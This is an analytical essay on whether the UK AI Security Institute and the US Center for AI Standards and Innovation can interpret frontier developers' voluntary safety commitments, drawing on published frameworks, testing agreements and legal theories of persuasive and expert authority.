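# Government AI safety institutes as interpreters of developers' safety commitments

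## The commitments, the two institutes and the powers they lack

Companies that build advanced AI have published safety commitments, which are promises about how they will test, secure, release or withhold their models. The wording is often ambiguous. A company may promise extra safeguards once a model can "significantly help" a novice make a chemical weapon, leaving readers to work out how much help is significant. Two government bodies test the models that these promises cover: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Neither can punish a company that breaks its promises. They might still settle what a promise means through their test reports and guidance, but that depends first on what the companies promised and what the two governments set these bodies up to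 do.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced in existence. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists nine American organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. The UK government's official page for the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gained further names on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) identified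 them as Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai, bringing the total to twenty.

AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduces all eight numbered paragraphs of the text, which the signatories accepted as "voluntary commitments". Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In it the company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless "adequately mitigated", explain how it would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

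Each company mostly judges for itself whether it is meeting the commitments. A signatory may continue developing and deploying a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk stays below its own threshold. It should consider the results of outside evaluations and take input from governments on where the thresholds lie, but in both cases only "as appropriate". The last paragraph of the commitments is the weakest, because signatories agree only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. On its face, a company could satisfy it by explaining that no outsider does. Signatories may also change their approach later, provided they make the change public and give reasons.

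The commitments involve governments chiefly as "home governments", meaning the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. None of the twenty signatories has its headquarters in Britain (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is Californian), so AISI can take part only as an outside evaluator or as some other "trusted actor" that a company or its home government accepts. CAISI is better placed because eleven of the twenty are American.

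The governments at Seoul did intend to help define severe risks. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers announced that 27 nations would develop shared risk thresholds and try to agree when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. Shared thresholds would have left much less for the companies to define themselves. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the companies' promises in May 2024 but thought other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

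### How a safety framework is built

A safety framework is mainly a set of promises that a company will have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and the frameworks have become a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

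OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires OpenAI to have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. So the people who decide what "sufficiently" means all answer to OpenAI or sit on its board. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

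Anthropic's framework is longer and, since this year, more hedged. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. A table in the policy lists capability thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do about each, and what it recommends for the whole industry. The first row concerns models able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. Anthropic's plan includes classifiers (programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), controlled exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways round the safeguards, and security controls. For the industry, it recommends a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause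 catastrophic harm.

Anthropic does not promise to follow the third column if its competitors do not. An earlier version of the policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what others did. Anthropic now argues that a developer which paused alone could leave the field to those with the weakest protections. With this change, an interpreter has to decide whether a sentence in the table is a promise, a plan or a recommendation before asking what it requires.

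The thresholds vary a good deal in precision from row to row. "Significantly help" isn't quantified, but the threshold for AI that automates AI research is. Anthropic will treat that threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if progress runs at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of that automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain from better algorithms, which makes ninefold progress. At double the rate, two such years fit into one, which makes 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress.

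Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It suggests that the best remedy would be third parties who decide which safety arguments are adequate. In the shorter run, standards-setting organisations or auditors might review these arguments under voluntary arrangements. This comes close to inviting an outside interpreter, though the interpreter would have to keep up with frequent revisions. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them in 2026.

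### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit, the government made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper, gives the institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute started with three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

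They said just as explicitly that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not determine government regulation, declare any system safe, or bear responsibility for decisions to release a model. Its evaluations would not be pass-or-fail tests or set conditions for deployment. The government did hope that companies would respond to the findings, and wrote of developing processes through which they would act where governments identified potential risks. But it envisaged no legal power to make them do so.

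In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, reported the change to Parliament on 24 February in a written statement, which a minister repeated in the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Kyle (2025) said the new name better described what the team had always done, which was to work on risks with security implications such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that the work does not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. But the founding paper had put biased outputs and discrimination among the institute's early priorities, so the change narrowed the range of subjects on which it might claim to speak. Kyle also called the National Cyber Security Centre, a separate body, the country's "national technical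 authority" for cyber-security, including that of AI, but did not give AISI a similar title.

The AI Security Institute is nonetheless well equipped. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. The founding paper promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show a continuing need for it.

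The institute's own website is out of date in placing it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would distribute that department's functions among others, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) gives the Cabinet Office responsibility for AISI. Two days later the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* placed AISI more exactly in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which houses 10 Downing Street and the core Cabinet Office functions. Consistent with this, the Cabinet Office published the September notice that Jade Leung had stepped back as AISI's chief technology officer to become its vice-chair, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI is now closer to the Prime Minister, in the same office as a new AI Taskforce whose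 remit is to unlock growth and transform public services.

Ministers could move the institute by announcement because its legal basis is a policy paper, not an Act of Parliament. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Rough (2026) reported in October, in the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, that the government had not introduced that legislation. It had taken powers to make regulations on AI safety, mainly with illegal AI-generated content in mind, but had not used them. In the meantime it relied on summits and on institutions that test models, chief among them AISI.

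### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American body also began in 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces it to an executive order President Biden issued that year. The Trump administration gave it its present name in June 2025. The centre went on testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although observers had expected a turn from safety towards speeding up AI.

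According to NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its current role as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing, collaborative research and developing best practice on commercial AI systems. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government who focus on national security concerns and give feedback on the evaluations.

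CAISI has had neither AISI's resources nor much stability. NIST gave no figure for staff or budget in May, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a "tiny" division in November, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. One director, Collin Burns, reportedly lasted four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would act in his place. The centre also had no statute of its own in the summer of 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had advanced a bill in late June, by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, to put the centre into law and authorise money for it.

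### The testing agreements

Both institutes see unreleased models because the developers let them. In 2023 the leading companies told the British Prime Minister that they would give the Taskforce priority access to their systems. In the new institute's founding paper, the government said only that it would "seek" the same access for the institute. AISI now reports that it has access to leading models before release and a privileged view of how companies develop them. It says it uses this access to support decisions on safety, which the companies still make themselves.

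The American arrangements are more formal. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024, and a spokesperson told Axios that these are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). NIST said the parties had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The terms of a developer's cooperation with CAISI can therefore change with the government's priorities as well as the developer's.

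NIST disclosed mostly the scope of the agreements. CAISI may evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST said the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", among other things, so even a bad result leads to a change only if the developer agrees to one.

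NIST did not publish the agreements with the announcement. It did not explain how much notice or time CAISI gets before a release, who may publish the findings, how either side can withdraw, or what happens when the evaluators and the company disagree about a result. NIST also did not say whether CAISI tests a model against the thresholds in the developer's own safety framework or only against CAISI's own measures. This omission matters more for the meaning of commitments, because a finding based on the developer's thresholds would bear directly on its promises, while someone would still have to work out how a finding based on CAISI's measures relates to them.

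### What neither body can do

So neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model, fine one that refuses, or stop a release. Access that depends on consent can also lapse, and it was interrupted in September 2026. Other authorities enforce the laws that draw on safety frameworks, so those laws do not give the institutes the powers they lack. There are proposals to grant the institutes statutory powers, but for now an institute cannot penalize a company for rejecting its interpretation of the company's promises.

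Neither government has asked its institute to say what the promises mean. The British founding paper came six months before the Seoul commitments, but Anthropic's first framework was already public, and the paper does not give the institute the task of interpreting such documents. It does suggest research on methods to verify compliance with "regulatory frameworks for AI", but that concerns law, not company promises. Ministers did not add the task when they renamed the institute in 2025 or when they moved it in 2026. Lutnick's designation of CAISI, as NIST describes it, does not include the task either.

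The institutes still have some indirect influence over what the commitments require, though less than an express mandate to interpret them would give. At Seoul the signatories promised to "take into account emerging best practice" in how they identify, assess and mitigate risks. CAISI's designation includes developing best practice, and the British government gave its institute a role in promoting best practice in evaluation. Each institute can therefore help shape the practice that the companies have promised to take into account.

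## How interpreting a commitment differs from testing, verifying and enforcing it

Neither institute has a mandate to say what the companies' promises mean, and neither could punish a company that rejected its view. Interpreting a promise means deciding what it requires, which is different from testing a model, checking whether a developer has kept its word, or imposing a consequence if it has not. An institute can interpret a promise without any power to punish, and someone has to interpret it before anyone can check compliance.

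### The four acts

Measurement means finding out what a model can do. It produces a number or a description, such as how many volunteers completed a laboratory task with the model's help. The result does not depend on what the developer has promised.

Interpreting a commitment means choosing among its possible readings and giving reasons for the choice. This produces a criterion that can be met or not met, for example that novices must succeed at least twice as often with the model as without it. An interpreter can do this before anyone has run an experiment.

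Verification means applying that test to the facts to determine whether a model has reached a threshold, or whether a developer has put the promised safeguards in place. Enforcement comes last and means imposing a legal consequence for a broken commitment, such as a fine or an order to withdraw a product. It requires both a finding of breach and legal power over the developer.

Verification depends on interpretation even when everyone agrees about what happened. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed several ways in which it had fallen short of "the full letter" of the requirements. In one case, it had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing how well models act on their own with tasks it thought were better. It acknowledged that an ambiguity in the policy "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update", which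 it had not made. Whether Anthropic had kept its promise depended on whether the policy required that update, and no further fact about the tests could settle this. Anthropic rewrote the text to remove the ambiguity.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes interpretation a separate job. A designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural commitments. The reviewer will need an interpretation of each commitment before checking it, and the officer responsible for providing one works for Anthropic.

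OpenAI went through most of the sequence in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. On 7 August, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. By 1 September, it had run more evaluations and announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. A developer may be unable to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold without having enough evidence to show that it has, so an interpreter also has to decide how sure a developer must be before a commitment applies.

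OpenAI explained in September that meeting the threshold meant Astra could, given suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every stage. OpenAI's framework is more demanding. It requires either working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" or the ability to devise and carry out new attack strategies from only a high-level goal. The September description may just be a simplification for a general audience, but a model could meet it without meeting the framework's full wording. Someone would then have to decide which description governs.

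OpenAI also said that Astra required stronger safeguards. The framework calls for them at this level, so OpenAI was carrying out a commitment rather than facing enforcement for breaking one.

Interpreting a commitment takes a text, reasons and someone willing to read them, but no legal power. In April 2026 Anthropic cleared up a doubt about its policy that readers had pointed out, without a regulator, a hearing or a threat of punishment. Anyone who later checked Anthropic's compliance knew better what to measure. Anthropic was clarifying its own words, and developers might ignore an institute that tried to clarify theirs, but the institute's reading could still be clear and well reasoned. Enforcement depends on interpretation, because a regulator that penalized a developer without interpreting its commitment could not say what the developer had done wrong.

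### Three sources of doubt

In April, Anthropic clarified a sentence in its policy that could be read in two ways. In version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and described it as compressing two years of progress into one. It later accepted that people could take this to mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and chose the first meaning. The current version, 3.4 of 8 July 2026, uses the phrase "double the rate of progress", with a note that this is not the same as doubling productivity.

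The two meanings give very different results when applied to Anthropic's own figures. In its example, doubling the rate turns ninefold progress in a year into 81-fold. Suppose instead that AI tools double what researchers achieve, so that the yearly gain from algorithms rises from threefold to ninefold while computing power still triples. Progress is then 3 × 9 = 27-fold. Since 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5, the company has made a year and a half of normal progress in one year, so it has not doubled the rate of progress even though its researchers are twice as productive.

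The clarified phrase still didn't specify the rate against which to measure the doubling. Progress might be steady or slowing overall, yet much faster than it would have been without AI tools. In July Anthropic decided that such a case would not count. The rate of progress must be at least double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The threshold needed two clarifications in less than five months, and Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

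Other words have a single meaning but no precise boundary. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, places a model at the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. (According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework.) Much of this threshold is clear. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what that person could have done otherwise, and OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Only "meaningful" is unclear. Saving a novice one minute in the library is not meaningful assistance, and enabling every novice to succeed surely is, but competent readers will disagree about many cases between these.

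The word "meaningful" has no precise boundary, so an interpreter has to draw one and defend it, usually by appealing to the purpose of the commitment. Here the purpose gives limited help, because OpenAI describes the danger behind the threshold as a "significantly increased" likelihood and frequency of terror attacks, and "significantly" is also vague. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risks raised a similar difficulty. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version of the framework as setting stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice.

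A clause may also leave the matter to the developer's judgement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The company's summary page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, includes the instruction "Where required or appropriate, involve external parties". The main difficulty is that Google DeepMind decides when this condition applies, and replacing the vague "appropriate" with a more precise word would not change that. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the new version an improvement overall, but one that still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

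Anthropic reserves a similar judgement for itself. It will treat its threshold for automated AI research as met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds. On 5 November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Because the commitment says "if we determine", such a finding by an outsider cannot trigger it until Anthropic adopts the finding.

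Anthropic made its own determination five days later. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company reported that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect". If the policy had covered only a doubling that Anthropic can "observe", the same evidence would not have been enough.

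### One trial, four answers

People can agree on a test's results and still disagree about what a commitment requires. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that gives novices "significant uplift" in a dangerous laboratory task. Evaluators randomly assign 200 novices to two equal groups, and 30 of the 100 with the model succeed, compared with 18 of the 100 with the internet alone. The developer and its critics accept these figures and agree that the trial was fair, but they disagree about whether the difference counts as "significant uplift" and therefore whether the developer must add the safeguards.

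| Reading of "significant uplift" | Result in the trial | Met? | Successes with the model needed to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The success rate rises by at least 20 percentage points | 12 points | No | 38 |
| The success rate is at least 1.5 times the rate with the internet alone | 1.67 times | Yes | 27 |
| The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level | p is about 0.047 | Yes, narrowly | 30 |
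| At least half of the novices succeed | 30% | No | 50 |

The p-value in the third row is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the model made no difference. Across both groups, 48 of 200 novices succeeded, or 24%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is therefore √(0.24 × 0.76 × 2/100), or about 0.060. The observed difference of 0.12 is 1.99 times as large, just above the 1.96 that the 5% level requires. The result would miss that level if one fewer novice had succeeded with the model, or if the analysis used a common correction for small samples, which raises the p-value to about 0.07. Even this apparently technical reading is therefore incomplete until someone chooses the statistical test.

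Some of the doubt in the example concerns the facts. The usual 95% confidence interval for the rise in the success rate runs from about 0.3 to 23.7 points, so the true rise could be above 20. A larger trial would narrow that range, but the readings of the commitment would still give different answers. Suppose evaluators repeat the trial with 10,000 novices in each group and again find success rates of 30% and 18%. The p-value falls to almost zero, but the rise is still 12 points, the ratio is still 1.67, and still fewer than half of the novices succeed.

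Some of these readings are better than others. "Uplift" implies a comparison, but the reading that requires half of the novices to succeed doesn't include one. If 60% could do the task with the internet alone, a useless model would meet that requirement. The statistical reading includes a comparison but uses the wrong sense of "significant". It concerns how confident evaluators can be that the model has some effect, not whether the effect is large. With 10,000 novices in each group, a rise from 18% to 19.2% would be statistically significant.

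Choosing between the two remaining readings is harder. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds only two points, while a rise from 60% to 85% adds 25 points but is less than 1.5 times the original rate. If the promise is meant to limit how many more people can do the dangerous task, percentage points seem the better measure because they show the number of extra successes directly. In the invented trial, that is 120 for every 1,000 novices who try. But 20 points would be a strangely high threshold if each success could kill thousands of people, so an interpreter who preferred percentage points would still have to defend that figure and might well end up with a lower one.

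Evaluators who publish only the two success rates have measured the model's effect. If they add that the model "does not provide significant uplift", they have also interpreted "significant uplift", whether or not they state their interpretation, and applied it to the results. The design of a trial can favour one interpretation before the trial begins.

### Whether only the developer can say what its promise means

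A developer might object that outsiders have no business interpreting its promise, because it made the promise voluntarily, wrote the words itself and can change them. Anthropic still described its policy as a "voluntary framework" in December 2026. On this view, the promise means whatever the developer meant by it, and an institute that offers another reading is inventing a new promise.

The objection is partly right. Developers know why they wrote a clause, so what they say about its purpose is good evidence of its meaning. When Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in July, it explained that it "intended to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up their own development. An outsider who ignored this explanation would probably misread the threshold.

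The people who receive a promise have only its words and the circumstances to go on. The eighteenth-century philosopher William Paley gave the example of the conqueror Timur, who promised a besieged garrison that he would shed no blood if it surrendered. The soldiers surrendered and he buried them alive. Timur may have meant his words in a private sense, but he still broke his promise. Paley concluded that a promise binds in the sense in which the person making it believed the other side understood it. If the promiser's private meaning always prevailed, nobody could safely rely on a promise, and there would be little reason to make one.

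Developers publish safety commitments so that others will rely on them. Sixteen companies gave theirs to governments at Seoul. OpenAI writes about building "confidence that we are meeting our commitments". Anthropic reported its November determination in a filing for investors. It has also promised, in some circumstances, to match rivals that have strong safety measures and to delay its own models until it can do so. To apply that promise, it would presumably have to judge rivals partly by what they have published, which it could hardly do if their words meant whatever they privately intended.

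The companies' own language also fits this view better than it fits the objection. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", which readers share. In 2024 it admitted that it had fallen short of the "full letter" of its policy. If only its intentions had counted, it could have replied that it never meant to require more than it had done.

A developer may change a promise, but it does not have sole authority over what the earlier words meant. A new version applies from then on, and conduct under the old version still has to be judged by the old text. Developers do not always separate clarifying a promise from changing it. Anthropic described its April changes as "mostly clarificatory", but acknowledged that the new definition of the threshold involved "some substantive changes" to reflect its underlying intent. Clarifications deserve more trust when they are made before anyone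 knows which reading will suit the developer. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that a company whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He would like companies to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count.

The developer therefore cannot be the only one to decide what a commitment means once others have relied on it, though it does not follow that an institute should decide instead. Reliance also does not always settle which reading is right. If a word has two meanings, reliance supports the one that the developer had reason to think its readers would adopt, but if the word is vague, reliance excludes only the extreme readings. Nobody who relied on the invented promise of safeguards against "significant uplift" could accept a test that a model would fail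 only if every novice succeeded, but they could not insist on a threshold of exactly 20 points either.

The argument is weakest where the text reserves discretion. Nobody can reasonably conclude from "where required or appropriate" that Google DeepMind will always involve outsiders. Readers can expect the company to consider honestly whether to involve them, and to decide for reasons connected with safety. An outsider could fairly criticise the company for never considering the question, or for deciding it on the basis of commercial convenience, but not merely for reaching a different answer.

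Even so, Anthropic's discretion is sometimes narrower than it looks. The words "if we determine" let Anthropic judge whether progress has doubled, but it cannot count a doubling of researchers' productivity instead, because its own definition excludes that. Anthropic must also obtain an external review of a risk report that covers highly capable models if the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that the redactions omit information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" in judging the risk. That decision belongs to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, its chief executive, its board or the trust that helps to oversee it. AISI employs safety researchers and could say with some credibility what they would consider important, but under Anthropic's policy it could not make the decision.

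## How a reading can carry weight without a sanction behind it

If AISI published its view of what a reasonable safety researcher would want to see in a risk report, Anthropic could ignore it without breaking any law. But courts, companies and officials follow many views they are free to ignore. Sometimes they think the author knows more than they do, and sometimes they expect everyone else to follow the view and don't want to be the exception. Either reason could give weight to an institute's reading of a safety commitment.

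### Binding, persuasive and expert authority

A reading has binding authority when others have a legal obligation to follow it. In *Authority and Authorities*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2008) compared this kind of authority to that of a parent who gives up explaining and tells a child, "Because I said so". The child is expected to obey because of who gave the order, whatever its merits. Similarly, a judge in a lower New York court must apply a ruling of the state's highest court even if she disagrees with it. No developer has a legal obligation to follow AISI's or CAISI's readings.

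Persuasive authority is weaker. Lawyers use the term for sources that a court may follow but is free to ignore, such as a ruling from another jurisdiction. An institute's reading would carry much weight of this kind only if developers routinely considered it and gave reasons for rejecting it, although nothing obliges them to. Schauer thinks the term nearly contradicts itself. If another court's reasoning convinces a judge, she would accept the same argument from anyone, so the court's authority plays no part. If she follows the court because of its standing, she need not find its reasoning convincing. Schauer would rather call such sources "optional".

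Schauer's own account of authority allows for this, though, because he does not think an authority must always prevail. He thinks an obligation to keep a lunch appointment remains even on a day when a sick relative matters more. An institute's reading could likewise be a reason to accept a conclusion because of who issued it, even if a better argument outweighs it. The Seoul signatories accepted something like this when they promised to take emerging best practice into account, although they kept wide discretion over how.

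Expert authority comes from the belief that whoever issued a reading knows more than the people who follow it. In one of Schauer's examples, a judge on the federal appeals court in Denver does not have to follow the New York appeals court on securities law, but she may trust its judgement more than her own and defer to it even when she suspects it is wrong. She is judging the other court's expertise without being an expert herself. AISI or CAISI would have this kind of authority only if developers, or people whose opinions matter to developers, trusted it in the same way.

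### A developer that knows its model better

The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, defended what he calls the service conception: a body has authority over people if they act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves. *The Service Conception*, a commentary on the theory, lists this as the first of three conditions and calls it the "normal justification thesis". A hiker who wants to avoid avalanches, for example, will probably do better to obey the avalanche service's closures than to trust her own look at the slope. She also has to let the closure replace her own judgement, because if she weighs every closure against her impression of the snow, she reintroduces the mistakes that the service could have helped her avoid.

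A developer already has reasons to keep its promises in the sense others relied on, and to avoid causing a catastrophe. Raz's test is therefore whether it would act on these reasons more reliably by adopting the institute's readings than by relying on its own. One reason to doubt that it would is that the developer knows its model better, since it trained the model, uses it every day and can run experiments for which an outside evaluator has neither the time nor the access. Raz's theory allows for this because, as Quigley explains, it exempts people from the state's authority in areas where they are experts. Quigley finds the exemption too narrow, since people can sometimes recognise a particular official mistake without being experts.

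The developer's better knowledge, however, is mostly about its own model. To decide what "significantly help" should mean in a promise about chemical weapons, an interpreter also needs to know what stops would-be attackers from succeeding and which kinds of help would matter most to them. Governments hold secret information on this that a developer may never see, and CAISI can draw on staff from other agencies. An institute that tests several companies' models can also compare how those companies use the same words. Anthropic's threshold on automated AI research is different, because Anthropic can observe how fast its own research is moving, while an institute mostly has to take its word for it. A developer could therefore have good reason to follow an institute's reading of a commitment on weapons but little reason to follow its reading of one on automated research.

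The developer also has a stake in the answer. Suppose it faces 100 doubtful cases, and the purpose of its commitment calls for the strict answer in 50 and the lenient answer in the other 50. The developer knows its model well and gets 45 of the lenient cases right. But strictness costs it money, and it wrongly chooses the lenient answer in 20 of the strict cases, so it is right 75 times in all. An institute that knows less about the model but has no money at stake gets 40 of each right, or 80 in all. The developer would therefore be right more often if it followed the institute. If its lead in knowledge were larger, it might get 85 right and do better alone. These figures are invented, but they show that knowing more does not necessarily make the developer the better interpreter. The institutes have interests too, since both belong to governments that want their AI industries to grow.

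Even if an institute passed the test, developers would need a way to know it had. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* sets out the condition that people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate. She criticises Raz's theory on this basis, but the condition is a sensible practical demand to make of a young institute. A developer can't tell whether an institute interprets commitments well if the institute publishes conclusions without reasons, or has no past interpretations to examine.

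Some critics object that Raz's test is too easy to pass. *The Role of Authority* argues that being able to play a useful role does not by itself give anyone authority. You might do better to follow a good financial adviser than to manage your own savings, but you don't wrong her by ignoring her advice. This seems right, and it means that the expertise of AISI and CAISI can give a developer a good reason to adopt their readings, but not a duty to do so. A body can also have authority in fact, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from moral authority. A state has authority in fact when people generally obey it because many of them, or important groups such as officials, believe that they should. If developers and their customers believed that they should follow an institute's readings, that would be enough to influence what commitments mean in practice.

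### What makes an official view persuasive

The best-known account of how much weight to give a non-binding official view comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Skidmore v. Swift & Co* (1944). Seven employees of a Texas packing plant had sued for overtime for the nights they spent on call in or near the company's fire hall. Alarms were rare, and the men slept, played games or listened to the radio. Congress had left it to the courts to decide whether such time counted as work, but the Administrator it had created to oversee the wage law had published guidance on waiting time. In his view, all the men's time on call counted except the hours they spent sleeping and eating.

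Justice Robert Jackson wrote for the Court that the Administrator's views did not bind judges but could properly guide them. A view's weight would depend on how thoroughly the official had considered the matter, whether the reasoning was valid, whether the view was consistent with earlier and later statements, and anything else that gave it "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". The Court sent the case back instead of simply adopting the Administrator's answer, because the trial court had wrongly assumed that waiting could not be work.

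People who cannot judge whether a reading is correct can still apply some of these factors. A hospital buying an AI model may not know whether "significant uplift" should mean a success rate 1.5 times as high or 20 percentage points higher. But it can check whether the institute considered both measures, explained its choice and used the same measure for the last developer it tested. If the institute used the ratio for one developer and percentage points for the next without explaining why, its reading would carry less weight, whichever measure was better.

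But the Administrator had advantages that the institutes lack. He could investigate employers and ask courts for injunctions against them, and the U.S. Supreme Court treated this as a reason to respect his views. His guidance determined when the government would go to court, so employers had reason to read it even if they found it badly argued. The justices thought courts should apply a different standard to private claims only for "very good reasons". Ludlum, of the National Agricultural Law Center, also notes that Congress had given the agency its work under the wage law. Neither government has asked its institute to interpret safety commitments. The judges also had to decide the workers' claim, whereas a developer doesn't have to respond to an institute's reading. The *Skidmore* factors are therefore a good guide to writing a persuasive reading, but weak evidence that developers will follow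 one.

### Two developers and a choice of readings

In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, the legal scholar Richard McAdams (2000) argued that an official statement can change behaviour even if its author knows no more than anyone else. Other official statements change behaviour by informing people, and *Compliance on the Cheap*, The New Rambler's review of a later book by McAdams, gives warnings about smoking as an example. McAdams's theory builds on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if they had arranged nothing. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points, because people settle on them when each expects the others to do so.

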